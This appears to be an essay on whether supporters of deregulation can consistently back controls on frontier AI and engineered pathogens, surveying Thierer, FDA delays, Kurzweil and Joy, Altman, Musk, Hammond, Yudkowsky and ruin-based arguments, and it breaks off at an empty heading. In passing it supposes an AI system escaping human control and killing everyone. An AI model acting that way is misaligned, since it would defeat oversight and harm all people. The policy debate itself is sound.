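# Whether dangerous technologies such as AI and biological weapons justify exceptions to deregulation

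## The presumption against regulation, and what an exception to it is

Deregulation is the removal or loosening of government rules on what people may build, sell and do. Its supporters want fewer rules for housing, medicine, energy and software because they think such rules raise prices and keep useful things from existing. Many of them still want governments to control a few technologies, chiefly engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered to make them more dangerous) and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Other supporters of deregulation think this is a mistake, and the two groups have argued about it for years.

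Both camps start from the deregulatory default, the presumption that the law should allow a new technology unless someone shows strong reasons against it. People who accept this default make an exception when they support a control on a particular technology. Someone who favours regulation in general, and wants rules for AI as well, is not making an exception.

### The default in its holders' own words

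The standard statement of the presumption against regulation is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), written at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Thierer starts from what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and sell something new. Under permissionless innovation, they don't need approval, and society deals with harms as they appear.

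Most importantly, under this presumption the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction, who must explain why experimentation should stop and support that explanation with an analysis of costs and benefits in the particular case. The inventor doesn't have to prove anything. Thierer denies that this position is absolutist and grants that "a dose of precautionary policy" may sometimes be necessary.

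Existing law still applies under the presumption against regulation. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the old general rules on injury, contract, property and crime already cover new machines, and that judges can extend them case by case. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still fraud. Supporters of the presumption oppose rules that take effect before any harm has happened.

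Thierer's favourite evidence is the internet. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPANET, the government network from which the internet grew, was illegal. Officials opened the network to business in the early 1990s, and online shops, search engines and social networks followed. While the ban lasted, nobody could see which services it was preventing. Thierer takes this idea from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who complained that people judge a policy by its visible effects and forget the unseen ones. The example is limited as evidence because the government was setting terms for its own network, not regulating a private industry, and because the results of allowing commercial email reveal little about technologies whose failures kill people.

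### Why its holders distrust rules made in advance

One reason for the presumption against regulation is that legislators who write rules for a young technology have to guess what people will use it for, and they can guess badly, as the officials who kept business off ARPANET did. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* applies to AI what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the "fatal conceit", the belief that planners can shape a society without the knowledge scattered among its members.

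But a technology's harms can be as surprising as its uses. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Poor foresight is a reason to doubt detailed rules, but not a reason to think the technology is safe.

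Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to try to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made most of the Act obsolete almost at once. Within agencies, Dickinson writes, the procedure for changing a rule grows so burdensome that officials stop trying, and the rule stays the same while the technology changes.

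The last reason is that people blame regulators for permitting something harmful but usually not for blocking something useful, because those who would have benefited never learn what they missed. Critics of regulation have developed this argument most fully for medicine, where rough estimates are possible.

### The two errors of a regulator

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. After Congress tightened the law in 1962, reviews typically took two years or more, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and by 1976 developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. The reviewer of an application can make two kinds of mistakes, which statisticians call type 1 and type 2 errors.

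| | The drug is beneficial | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves it | Correct decision | Type 1 error: the drug injures patients whom everyone can identify |
| The FDA delays or refuses it | Type 2 error: patients die of their disease, and hardly anyone connects the deaths with the decision | Correct decision |

The main example of a type 1 error is thalidomide, a sedative that other countries allowed on the market while the FDA withheld approval. German doctors began prescribing it in 1957, and companies sold it in more than 40 countries before its link to severe birth defects became clear. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* observes that the FDA's defenders always return to this case.

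Critics of the FDA often cite beta blockers, heart drugs that lower the risk of a second heart attack. European doctors were using them widely by the mid-1970s, but the FDA held up approvals and ordered long animal studies because some of the drugs had caused cancer in animals. Econlib, an economics reference site, reports an estimate that beta blockers would have saved at least ten thousand American lives a year during the delay. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* attributes about 30,000 deaths to the three years between British and American approval, or ten thousand a year. A column in The Daily Signal puts the deaths as high as 100,000. It relies on the FDA's statement, when it approved one such drug in 1981, that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. About six years at that rate gives the column's total.

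These figures are rough. "Up to 17,000" is an upper limit, and multiplying by the length of the delay assumes that nearly every suitable patient would have had the drug from the first day. Those who did the multiplication also oppose the FDA, and the agency's defenders dispute the size of the losses. The reasoning still holds, however. The lower estimate is 10,000 lives a year. If there was a one in ten chance that the drugs caused cancer in humans as well, those cancers would have had to kill more than 100,000 people a year for waiting to save lives on balance. Perhaps an official could have made that case, but only by comparing the two errors, which the FDA's critics say the agency had little reason to do.

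Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said he could not find one case in the agency's history where a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too many to count. The essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

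The same essay also suggests that type 2 errors may be worse. An approved drug that turns out to be harmful sets off complaints, lawsuits and a medical review, so the mistake tends to get corrected. Nothing similar happens when a good drug goes unapproved. Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023), following the economist Sam Peltzman, calls it possible and "perhaps even probable" that the 1962 law has caused more deaths than it prevented, though this remains uncertain. The argument about correction is the strongest one for the presumption against regulation, but it depends on the fact that a company can withdraw a bad drug after it injures some patients, which protects the others.

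### The precautionary principle, and its own risks

The precautionary principle, the rival of permissionless innovation, is the policy of restricting an activity that may do serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. In its strong form, as Winter and Bullock state it, the principle forbids any action that might endanger health or safety until the person who wants to take it proves that it is safe. In the weak form, which the European Union endorses, a regulator may act before there is proof but must consider the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate. Some scholars defend a narrower version for catastrophic harm, arguing that even a small chance of a harm such as extinction outweighs a large and likely benefit.

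The standard objection is that precautions carry their own risks, as the beta-blocker delay did. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Thierer follows closely here, called the strong precautionary principle "trial without error". He argued that if people must know how something will turn out before they try it, they can't try anything, and existing dangers remain. It seems to me that nobody has answered this argument against the strong form.

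The objection defeats the strong form, which counts only one of the regulator's two errors, but it has much less force against the weak form, which already counts both. Thierer defines the principle in its strong form, which is easier to refute.

### When Thierer himself would restrict

Thierer accepts that governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. He would allow at least light precaution where a technology threatens harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic". A table in the book adds a fifth condition, that the harm should be highly probable. He lists all five conditions, joined by "and", in an undated interview, the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*.

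Read strictly, that is a very demanding test. A technology with a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred million people has an expected loss of a million deaths, which any cost-benefit analysis would treat as enormous, yet it fails the test because the harm is not highly probable. Thierer recommends both the test and cost-benefit analysis, which give different answers in this case. The word "immediate" raises a similar difficulty. Winter and Bullock, who also want to avoid overregulation, point out that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

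Thierer has sometimes put it more loosely when discussing the worst dangers. In a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2020), he said that genuine existential threats would still need "hard law", meaning binding rules. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023) grants that killer robots might require some precautionary regulation, but calls bans and pauses on AI development futile because many countries would refuse to join them. For Thierer, then, a control can be a bad idea even when a technology is dangerous enough to justify it.

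### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or property from which humanity could recover. For example, if an engineered virus killed a hundred million people, nearly 99 per cent of the world's population would survive to rebuild. An existential risk is a risk of irreversible collapse or of human extinction, which would happen if an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone.

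Thierer wants to reserve "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence, and complains that writers who apply it to social media are inflating the threat. The distinction matters because the presumption against regulation relies on learning from mistakes, which is impossible if nobody survives them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thierer quotes, concludes that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Bostrom does not infer that technology should stop, which he thinks would require ending almost all invention everywhere. Technology's good record does not settle the matter either. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* accepts that the balance so far is "overwhelmingly positive", but warns that the most important risks, including new biological weapons, may not have appeared yet.

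### What an exception may consist of

People who call for "regulation" of a dangerous technology may mean very different things. From lightest to heaviest, the main controls are these:

1. Disclosure. A developer must publish or report what it is doing about the dangers of its product. California and New York require this of frontier AI developers.
2. Liability. A developer needs nobody's permission but must pay for harm after it has happened.
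3. Outside testing. Someone independent of the developer examines the product. A bill by the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make this compulsory for the most powerful AI models, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains in its support.
4. Licensing. Nobody may sell the product, or in some versions develop it, without official approval. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, proposed treating AI models as the FDA treats drugs, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication.
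5. A moratorium. Work stops for a set period or until someone meets a condition. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.
6. A ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

The order holds only for controls of similar scope. A ban on one pathogen burdens far fewer people than a licence for all software. Testing also becomes much like licensing when a developer must pass the test before selling its product, but many who presume against regulation still distinguish the two. Pethokoukis (2026) does so in his title, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*. He wrote after Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had alarmed officials with its ability to break into computers, and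 he argued that the right answer had not changed.

An unnecessary disclosure rule wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban can forfeit all the benefits a technology would have brought, so heavier controls need better evidence. They also need some prospect of working, or they sacrifice benefits without reducing the danger. What must be true of a technology, and of the proposed control, before someone who favors deregulation by default should abandon that default?

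## Technology enthusiasts who have supported controls, and what they asked for

Several well-known technology enthusiasts have favored deregulation for most technologies but supported controls on one or two. The earliest of them worried about engineered viruses and self-replicating machines, while most of the later ones worry about AI.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the 1918 influenza virus

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms and molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species (Joy 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us*). He dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that technology will keep accelerating. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up whole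 fields.

In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the danger, and expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought relinquishment on Joy's scale was cruel and unworkable. Giving up biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that nobody was going to develop their treatments. Nanotechnology isn't a single project that a government could cancel, because it grows out of every industry's efforts to make things smaller. Banning a broad field would also drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

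Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed that engineers never build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. A related proposal would forbid self-copying machines to carry their own instructions. They would have to fetch them from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulatory oversight, computer-assisted police surveillance, and defences designed for each technology.

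Kurzweil's evidence that people could manage such dangers was the computer virus. He said computer viruses did less than a tenth of 1 per cent as much harm as computers and networks did good, but he gave no source for the figure. Engineers can also study the first infections and repair the machines, whereas a fast and deadly pathogen might not give people the chance to learn from their mistakes. Kurzweil's answer was a prediction that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

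Five years later, Kurzweil and Joy agreed about the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. In October 2005, scientists announced they had reconstructed the virus, which killed 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil wanted the government to remove the genome immediately, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). He then wrote an article with Joy for the New York Times.

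Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called the publication of the 1918 flu genome "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They argued that building a bomb also takes plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone with the genome needs no rare material and could try adding the virus's eight genes to an ordinary flu strain. They estimated that a bomb in a modern city could kill up to a million people, and that a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions or more.

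Kurzweil and Joy asked for narrow controls. Scientists could still publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the 1918 flu virus was so deadly, and could share the exact sequence with colleagues who gave security assurances. They wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally to limit publication of such genomes, and a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. They left open how much of this governments should enforce, and admitted that it was probably too late to restrict the 1918 genome.

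Supporters of publication said the sequence would help scientists worldwide detect and resist the next pandemic. Sharing it only with trusted scientists would keep much of that benefit, but someone would have to decide whom to trust, and they might exclude useful researchers in poor countries.

Kurzweil still described himself as a "tech optimist" when he republished the article in 2020, and he fits the definition of someone making an exception fairly well. Joy fits it badly, because his proposal to abandon whole fields of research shows that he did not start from a strong presumption in favour of new technology.

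### Altman before OpenAI

Sam Altman first called for AI regulation in early 2015, before the founding of OpenAI, which he now runs. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. A machine could kill everyone without malice, he argued, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands, by using up resources that people need while it pursued some other goal.

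In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in the first week of March, Altman wrote that he believed technology was "often over-regulated", but that regulation was good when humanity's survival was in question. He wanted a new agency because he thought the US government had lost the trust of technologists. Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked, and officials would look for groups developing such systems elsewhere. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, get human approval each time software improved itself, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents.

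Altman also wanted the law to require that the first superhuman system be unable to harm humanity, watch for rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise leave the world alone. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to build such a system. Until somebody learned how, the requirement would in practice have been a ban, so it was much more restrictive than the rest of his list, though he presented it as one item among five.

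OpenAI was more explicit in 2023 about where the exception should begin. In a post quoted by the blog Jabberwocking, the company said that developers working below "a significant capability threshold" should face no licences or audits. The blogger guessed that superintelligence was nearly twenty years away and called the proposal "pie in the sky" because it would regulate nothing that existed.

### Musk from 2017 to 2026

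Elon Musk has argued for an exception to deregulation more often than anyone else of comparable fame. In July 2017 he spoke to a meeting of American state governors. According to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017), he first asked some of them to lift the laws that stopped his company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, and then asked for regulation of AI.

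In e-Discovery Team's transcript *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk said that governments normally set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass. He could accept this for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, whose failures harm some people but not society as a whole. He called AI "a rare case" in which rules had to come first, because he thought it endangered civilisation itself. He said companies could not slow down on their own because each feared that a competitor would crush it. He therefore wanted regulators to make all of them stop until the work was safe. He added that he was "against over regulation for sure".

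Some of the governors doubted that they should regulate a technology still in development. Musk answered that the government should first gain "insight" into the research, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. That step would restrict research far less than halting every laboratory.

In August 2024 Musk endorsed a California bill, SB 1047, which he described as a "tough call". According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, it would have required developers who spent more than $100 million building a model to test its safety and adopt safeguards. The state attorney general could have sued if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Fortune (2024) lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the bill's opponents, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. Governor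 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anonymous accounts say that Musk lobbied against an executive order on AI in May 2026, which he denies. The order, which President Trump called off signing, would have asked companies to show the government their strongest models before release. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* relays a Washington Post report, based on three unnamed people, that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, contacted Trump beforehand. Musk replied that this was false, that he still did not know what the order contained, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, which prints the denial, notes that Politico and other outlets had described only a call from Sacks. When Trump signed a similar order in June, Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved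 AI Executive Order*, still counted Musk among those who had applied pressure.

Four months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay saying that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Musk responded within hours that "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access to OpenAI's systems that employees have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

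### Hammond's thresholds and Yudkowsky's moratorium

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues for general deregulation with a particular exception more clearly than Musk or Altman. His *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) says that the best response to AI probably joins "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". One of his more unusual reasons for deregulating is that AI could make every existing law much stricter without anyone having voted for that. Legislators write laws expecting that officials will catch only some offenders, but if AI makes monitoring cheap, officials could catch nearly all of them. For example, drivers who can now break a speed limit most days without a fine would be fined every time.

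Hammond's exception covers the few companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He would require them to disclose what they are doing and test their models for safety, and the government would identify them by training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model. He thinks this is a lighter rule than regulating the uses of AI, and that the many people who favour markets and would rather regulate uses have misjudged this. A rule about uses can reach every employer, bank and hospital that buys an AI product (he cites the European Union's AI Act), whereas a rule for training runs that cost over $100 million reaches only a handful of firms.

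He concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and recommends the threshold as a temporary one. Engineers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold would eventually miss dangerous models.

Hammond opposes restricting AI abilities that are already widespread and calls such restrictions pointless in a free society. But he predicted that within two years the leading models would be so dangerous that even many supporters of open release would object to releasing them. By May 2026, Anthropic was refusing to release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability. That supports his prediction about danger, but it doesn't show what supporters of open release think.

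Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, asks for the strictest controls. Although he is broadly a libertarian, he wants an international moratorium on training AI models above a certain size, to allow time to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. He thinks people may need a crash programme to raise human intelligence before they can solve it. In an essay for Time magazine in March 2023, he explained that he had declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy by airstrike a data centre that broke the ban.

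| Person | General view of regulation | Exception | Control asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Technology should advance, and giving it up would be "economic suicide" | Self-copying machines; genomes of deadly viruses | Narrow bans and regulatory oversight (2000); limits on publication (2005) |
| Bill Joy | No clear presumption against it | Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology; genomes of deadly viruses | An end to research in whole fields (2000); limits on publication (2005) |
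| Sam Altman | Technology is "often over-regulated" | Superhuman machine intelligence | A new agency, demonstrations of capability and required safeguards (2015); outside evaluators and a slower pace (2026) |
| Elon Musk | Opposed to "over regulation" | AI | A halt until regulators are satisfied (2017); required testing and lawsuits by the state (2024); a slower pace (2026) |
| Samuel Hammond | Most sectors need deregulation | Companies building the most capable AI | Disclosure and safety testing above a compute threshold |
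| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Broadly libertarian | Training of very large AI models | An international moratorium |

Other people who generally dislike regulation have accepted some controls on AI, including the blogger Scott Alexander, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

### Opposing regulation for its effects, or because it violates rights

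A libertarian who asks a government to restrict something may look inconsistent. Whether he is depends on why he opposed regulation to begin with.

Some libertarians oppose regulation because they believe it violates people's right to use their property and make bargains as they choose. In their view, an expected benefit can't by itself justify an exception. To support one, they would have to argue that building a dangerous machine violates other people's rights, for instance by exposing them to a risk of death they never accepted.

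Others oppose regulation because of its effects, chiefly that it delays or prevents progress. Their objection holds only if that progress is good. If one of them comes to believe that a particular kind of progress will kill everyone, they have a reason to want regulation that slows it down.

This argument doesn't require trusting officials more than before. If a government ordered AI safety tests that were too poor to ever catch a dangerous system, the tests would still delay developers by several months. A libertarian who only wants time for researchers to solve the technical problem can support the tests even if he expects them to fail, so the objection that governments are incompetent doesn't undermine his position.

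One of the better objections is that extra time may not help much. Stopping the manufacture of computer chips for a year in 2003 would have delayed AI by up to a year, but researchers would have learned almost nothing from the delay about controlling the models of the 2020s. A pause on training large models today could have a similar flaw. Engineers would keep improving their methods and companies would keep saving money for when the pause ended, so progress might then jump. Meanwhile, safety researchers would have gone without the more capable models they need to study. Delaying a model's release until someone has tested it avoids much of this problem.

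Another objection is that a government may prevent extinction and then do something terrible with the AI it controls. Suppose that without regulation there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity survives and stays free, and that otherwise everyone dies. Regulation doubles the chance of survival to 40 per cent, but in three out of four of those cases a government uses AI to rule permanently, so the chance of surviving in freedom falls to 10 per cent. If extinction counts as 0 and a free future as 1, the value without regulation is 0.2, and the value with it is 0.1 plus 0.3 times the value of life under the tyranny. Regulation is better only if that life is worth more than a third as much as a free one. These numbers are invented, but a libertarian who fears both AI and the state has to estimate the same quantities.

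Altman, Musk and Hammond all base their case for controls on consequences. But only Musk, Yudkowsky and, since 2026, Altman have asked for a slowdown, so the argument for buying time does not explain every exception to deregulation. Hammond wants the government to be able to see what the leading companies are building. He says even someone who doubts that superhuman AI is near can support this, because it keeps the government's options open with little downside.

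### Why these advocates are not a sample of libertarians

Supporters of AI regulation like to point out that even some libertarians want it. How strong this evidence is depends on how people come to call for rules.

Libertarians who call for AI rules could be far more frightened of AI than the other people calling for them, even if libertarians in general are no more frightened than anyone else. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias. It would occur if, for example, everyone had two unrelated scores from 0 to 10, one for fear of AI and one for comfort with regulation, and people called for rules when their scores added up to at least 12. Someone who scored 8 for comfort with regulation would need a fear score of only 4, while a libertarian who scored 2 would need a 10.

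Libertarians who call for AI rules do so because they are unusually pessimistic about AI, so their views are very weak evidence of how dangerous libertarians in general think it is. Their support rules out the explanation that they fear AI because they enjoy regulating, but it isn't independent evidence that the fear is correct. To judge whether it is correct, one would want to know how many equally well-informed libertarians looked at the same facts and were not persuaded, and the list above leaves them out.

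How pessimistic someone must be to support a control also depends on the control. Yudkowsky's moratorium makes sense only to someone who thinks disaster is likely or nearly so. Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* That is alarming, but it still makes survival much more likely. Disclosure is such a light burden that mild worry is enough to justify it. A libertarian who supports only disclosure may therefore be close to typical, while one who supports a moratorium almost certainly isn't.

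### Whether some of the support is strategic

Some technology enthusiasts who call for controls may not mean what they say. A company that wants to avoid binding rules can praise regulation in general, then oppose a particular bill as a bad one. Legislators may believe the company because it has asked for rules for years. A large company may also want rules that burden smaller rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture. In 2017, some critics already suspected Musk of using his warnings about AI to improve his brand.

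There is little reason to suspect most of the people in the table of self-interest. Kurzweil and Joy had nothing obvious to gain from keeping an influenza genome secret, and neither Hammond nor Yudkowsky sells AI models. The suspicion does matter for Altman and Musk, because their companies sell AI models.

An advocate's behaviour can help show whether their support for controls is sincere or strategic. A sincere advocate should sometimes back a specific rule that would bind their own company, at a time when it might pass. They should hold the same view before and after acquiring a commercial interest, in private and in public, and keep stating it when a powerful ally objects. Opposing every bill without ever naming an acceptable one is much stronger evidence of insincerity than opposing a single bill, which may be a bad one.

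Altman's 2015 posts do well on this test because he wrote them before he had an AI company to protect. OpenAI did worse in August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress, not California, should make such rules. Altman's 2026 promise to admit outside evaluators would place a real burden on OpenAI if he keeps it.

The best evidence that Musk was sincere is his support for California's SB 1047, which would probably have bound his own AI company, xAI. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) reports him saying that his support was consistent with what he had been saying for 20 years. But the bill would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing that year. In 2023 he had signed the open letter asking for a pause, then launched xAI a few months later.

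Musk's three-word endorsement of Amodei's essay is weaker evidence. Grech (2026) observes in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by making it. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called the case for slowing down a "sick conspiracy", and Grech wrote on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended that case. A reliable record of when Musk and Trump spoke in May 2026 would be more informative than any of these statements, because it would show whether Musk had privately opposed a control far milder than the ones he had asked for in public.

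## The argument from ruin: a good bet is no reason to stake everything

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that rules meant to prevent small harms have done enormous damage in housing, medicine and energy. In 2023 he explained why he would still make an exception for AI. He was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared AI's opponents with the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Aaronson said that those activists never doubted they were saving the world, but that they had made people burn more fossil fuel. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, so he needed a reason for restricting AI that would not equally have justified the campaign against nuclear power, and he took one from gambling.

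### A bet with favourable odds

A gambler has $1,000 and may bet once a day on a coin flip. If he guesses right he wins as much as he staked, and if he guesses wrong he loses the stake. Suppose he guesses right 75 per cent of the time, so every dollar he stakes becomes $1.50 on average. How much should he stake each day?

If he stakes everything five times, he ends with $32,000 when all five guesses are right and with nothing otherwise. The chance of five right guesses is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. His average result is therefore about $7,594, but 76 per cent of the time he goes broke. After fifty such bets the average is about $640 billion, all of which comes from a chance of less than one in a million that he owns more money than exists in the world. Staking $1 a day is safe and nearly useless, since five bets bring him to only $1,002.50 on average. (Alexander's figure of $1,008 is a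 slip.)

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. He wins three bets in four over the long run, so the logarithm of his wealth grows on average by

0.75 ln(1 + f) + 0.25 ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is largest when f = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so he should stake half.

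| Stake each time | Average after five bets | After a typical run of three wins and one loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,002 |
| Half | $3,052 | $1,687.50 |
| 90 per cent | $6,410 | $686 |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 |

If the gambler stakes half his money on each bet, it typically grows by about 14 per cent a bet. If he stakes more than about 84 per cent, he typically loses money, even though the odds favour him and the average outcome keeps rising.

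Alexander thinks science and technology are also bets with excellent odds. Society has lost some of them, including leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide, but it mostly recovered and gained far more from the bets it won. He says that if countries had built nuclear plants at full speed, there might have been one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, but cleaner air would have saved tens of thousands of lives a year. A society should take nearly every bet of this kind.

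A technology that could kill everyone is different because a bet on it stakes everything. Alexander imagines ten gambles like nuclear power and ten like AI, each with even odds of going well. After the ten like nuclear power, some people have died in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. After the ten like AI, the chance that anyone is still alive is 1 in 1,024.

This comparison depends mostly on the even odds. If each gamble had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten about 90 per cent of the time, and at one in 10,000 it would survive 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is that small can accept Alexander's reasoning and still want to build it.

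### Whether the rule fits a bet made once

Over a long enough series of bets, a gambler who follows the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. But this doesn't help someone who will bet only once, and humanity may build superhuman AI only once. For a single bet, the right stake depends on how much the gambler values each outcome. If every extra dollar is worth the same to him, he should stake everything. He should stake half only if each doubling of his money is worth the same to him, meaning that he values money logarithmically.

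But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler with these preferences would refuse any bet that had the slightest chance of leaving him with nothing, however large the prize. Alexander doesn't want a society to behave like this. He grants that the first vaccination had some tiny chance of producing a germ that killed everybody, and he would find it depressing if people never tried to build AI.

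So the Kelly criterion works better here as an analogy than as a formula. Its point that someone who loses everything can't bet again still applies to a single bet. A society that turns down a technology this decade can usually adopt it in the next, but it can't undo a choice that leads to its extinction.

Alexander's critics can fairly reply that the criterion also favours splitting a large bet into small ones. AI research consists of many projects, and developers can build one model, see how it behaves, and then decide whether to build a stronger one. That works as long as people survive each failure and learn from it what the next model might do.

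### Harm that stays local and harm that spreads

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) turns the gambler's problem into a rule for governments. It defines ruin as a loss from which a system can never recover, such as the extinction of a species. Taking a small chance of ruin once looks reasonable, but the same reasoning makes it look reasonable the next time. If the chance is one in 10,000 each time, the probability of ruin reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 exposures and keeps rising towards certainty with more.

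They want governments to compare costs and benefits in the ordinary way when a harm would stay local. If the harm could spread through the whole world and never be undone, they would require whoever proposes the activity to show with near certainty that it is safe. Doubts about the science make this rule stricter, because unreliable models widen the range of possible outcomes, and the worst of those outcomes is ruin.

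Taleb and his co-authors use the rule to distinguish nuclear energy from genetically modified crops, both of which many environmentalists opposed. They leave small amounts of nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis because a reactor accident can be terrible, but its damage has a limited reach and scientists have studied it for decades. They would apply the precautionary principle only if the world used nuclear energy in very large quantities. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because the crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

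This is a better answer to Aaronson's comparison than the Kelly criterion is, because it gives a reason to treat AI or an engineered virus differently from a power station. It also rebuts the complaint that a cautious person could never cross the road. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't endanger everyone else, and other people may learn from the accident.

The rule has a serious flaw, however, because it can't rank two policies that both carry some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that any chance of it outweighs any benefit. But infinite harm multiplied by one in a billion is the same as infinite harm multiplied by one half. Refusing a technology may also carry a risk of ruin. A ban on genetically modified crops, for instance, might leave the world slightly more exposed to a plant disease that caused a global famine.

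They avoid the worst of this by treating some risks as practically zero, because nature has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years. No new technology has such a record, so the rule applies to anything that spreads, including "golden rice", a crop modified to supply vitamin A to poor people who lack it. They compare the argument that such crops prevent hunger to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. A supporter of deregulation who adopted the rule would have to make exceptions for much more than pathogens and AI.

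### Destruction that anyone could cause

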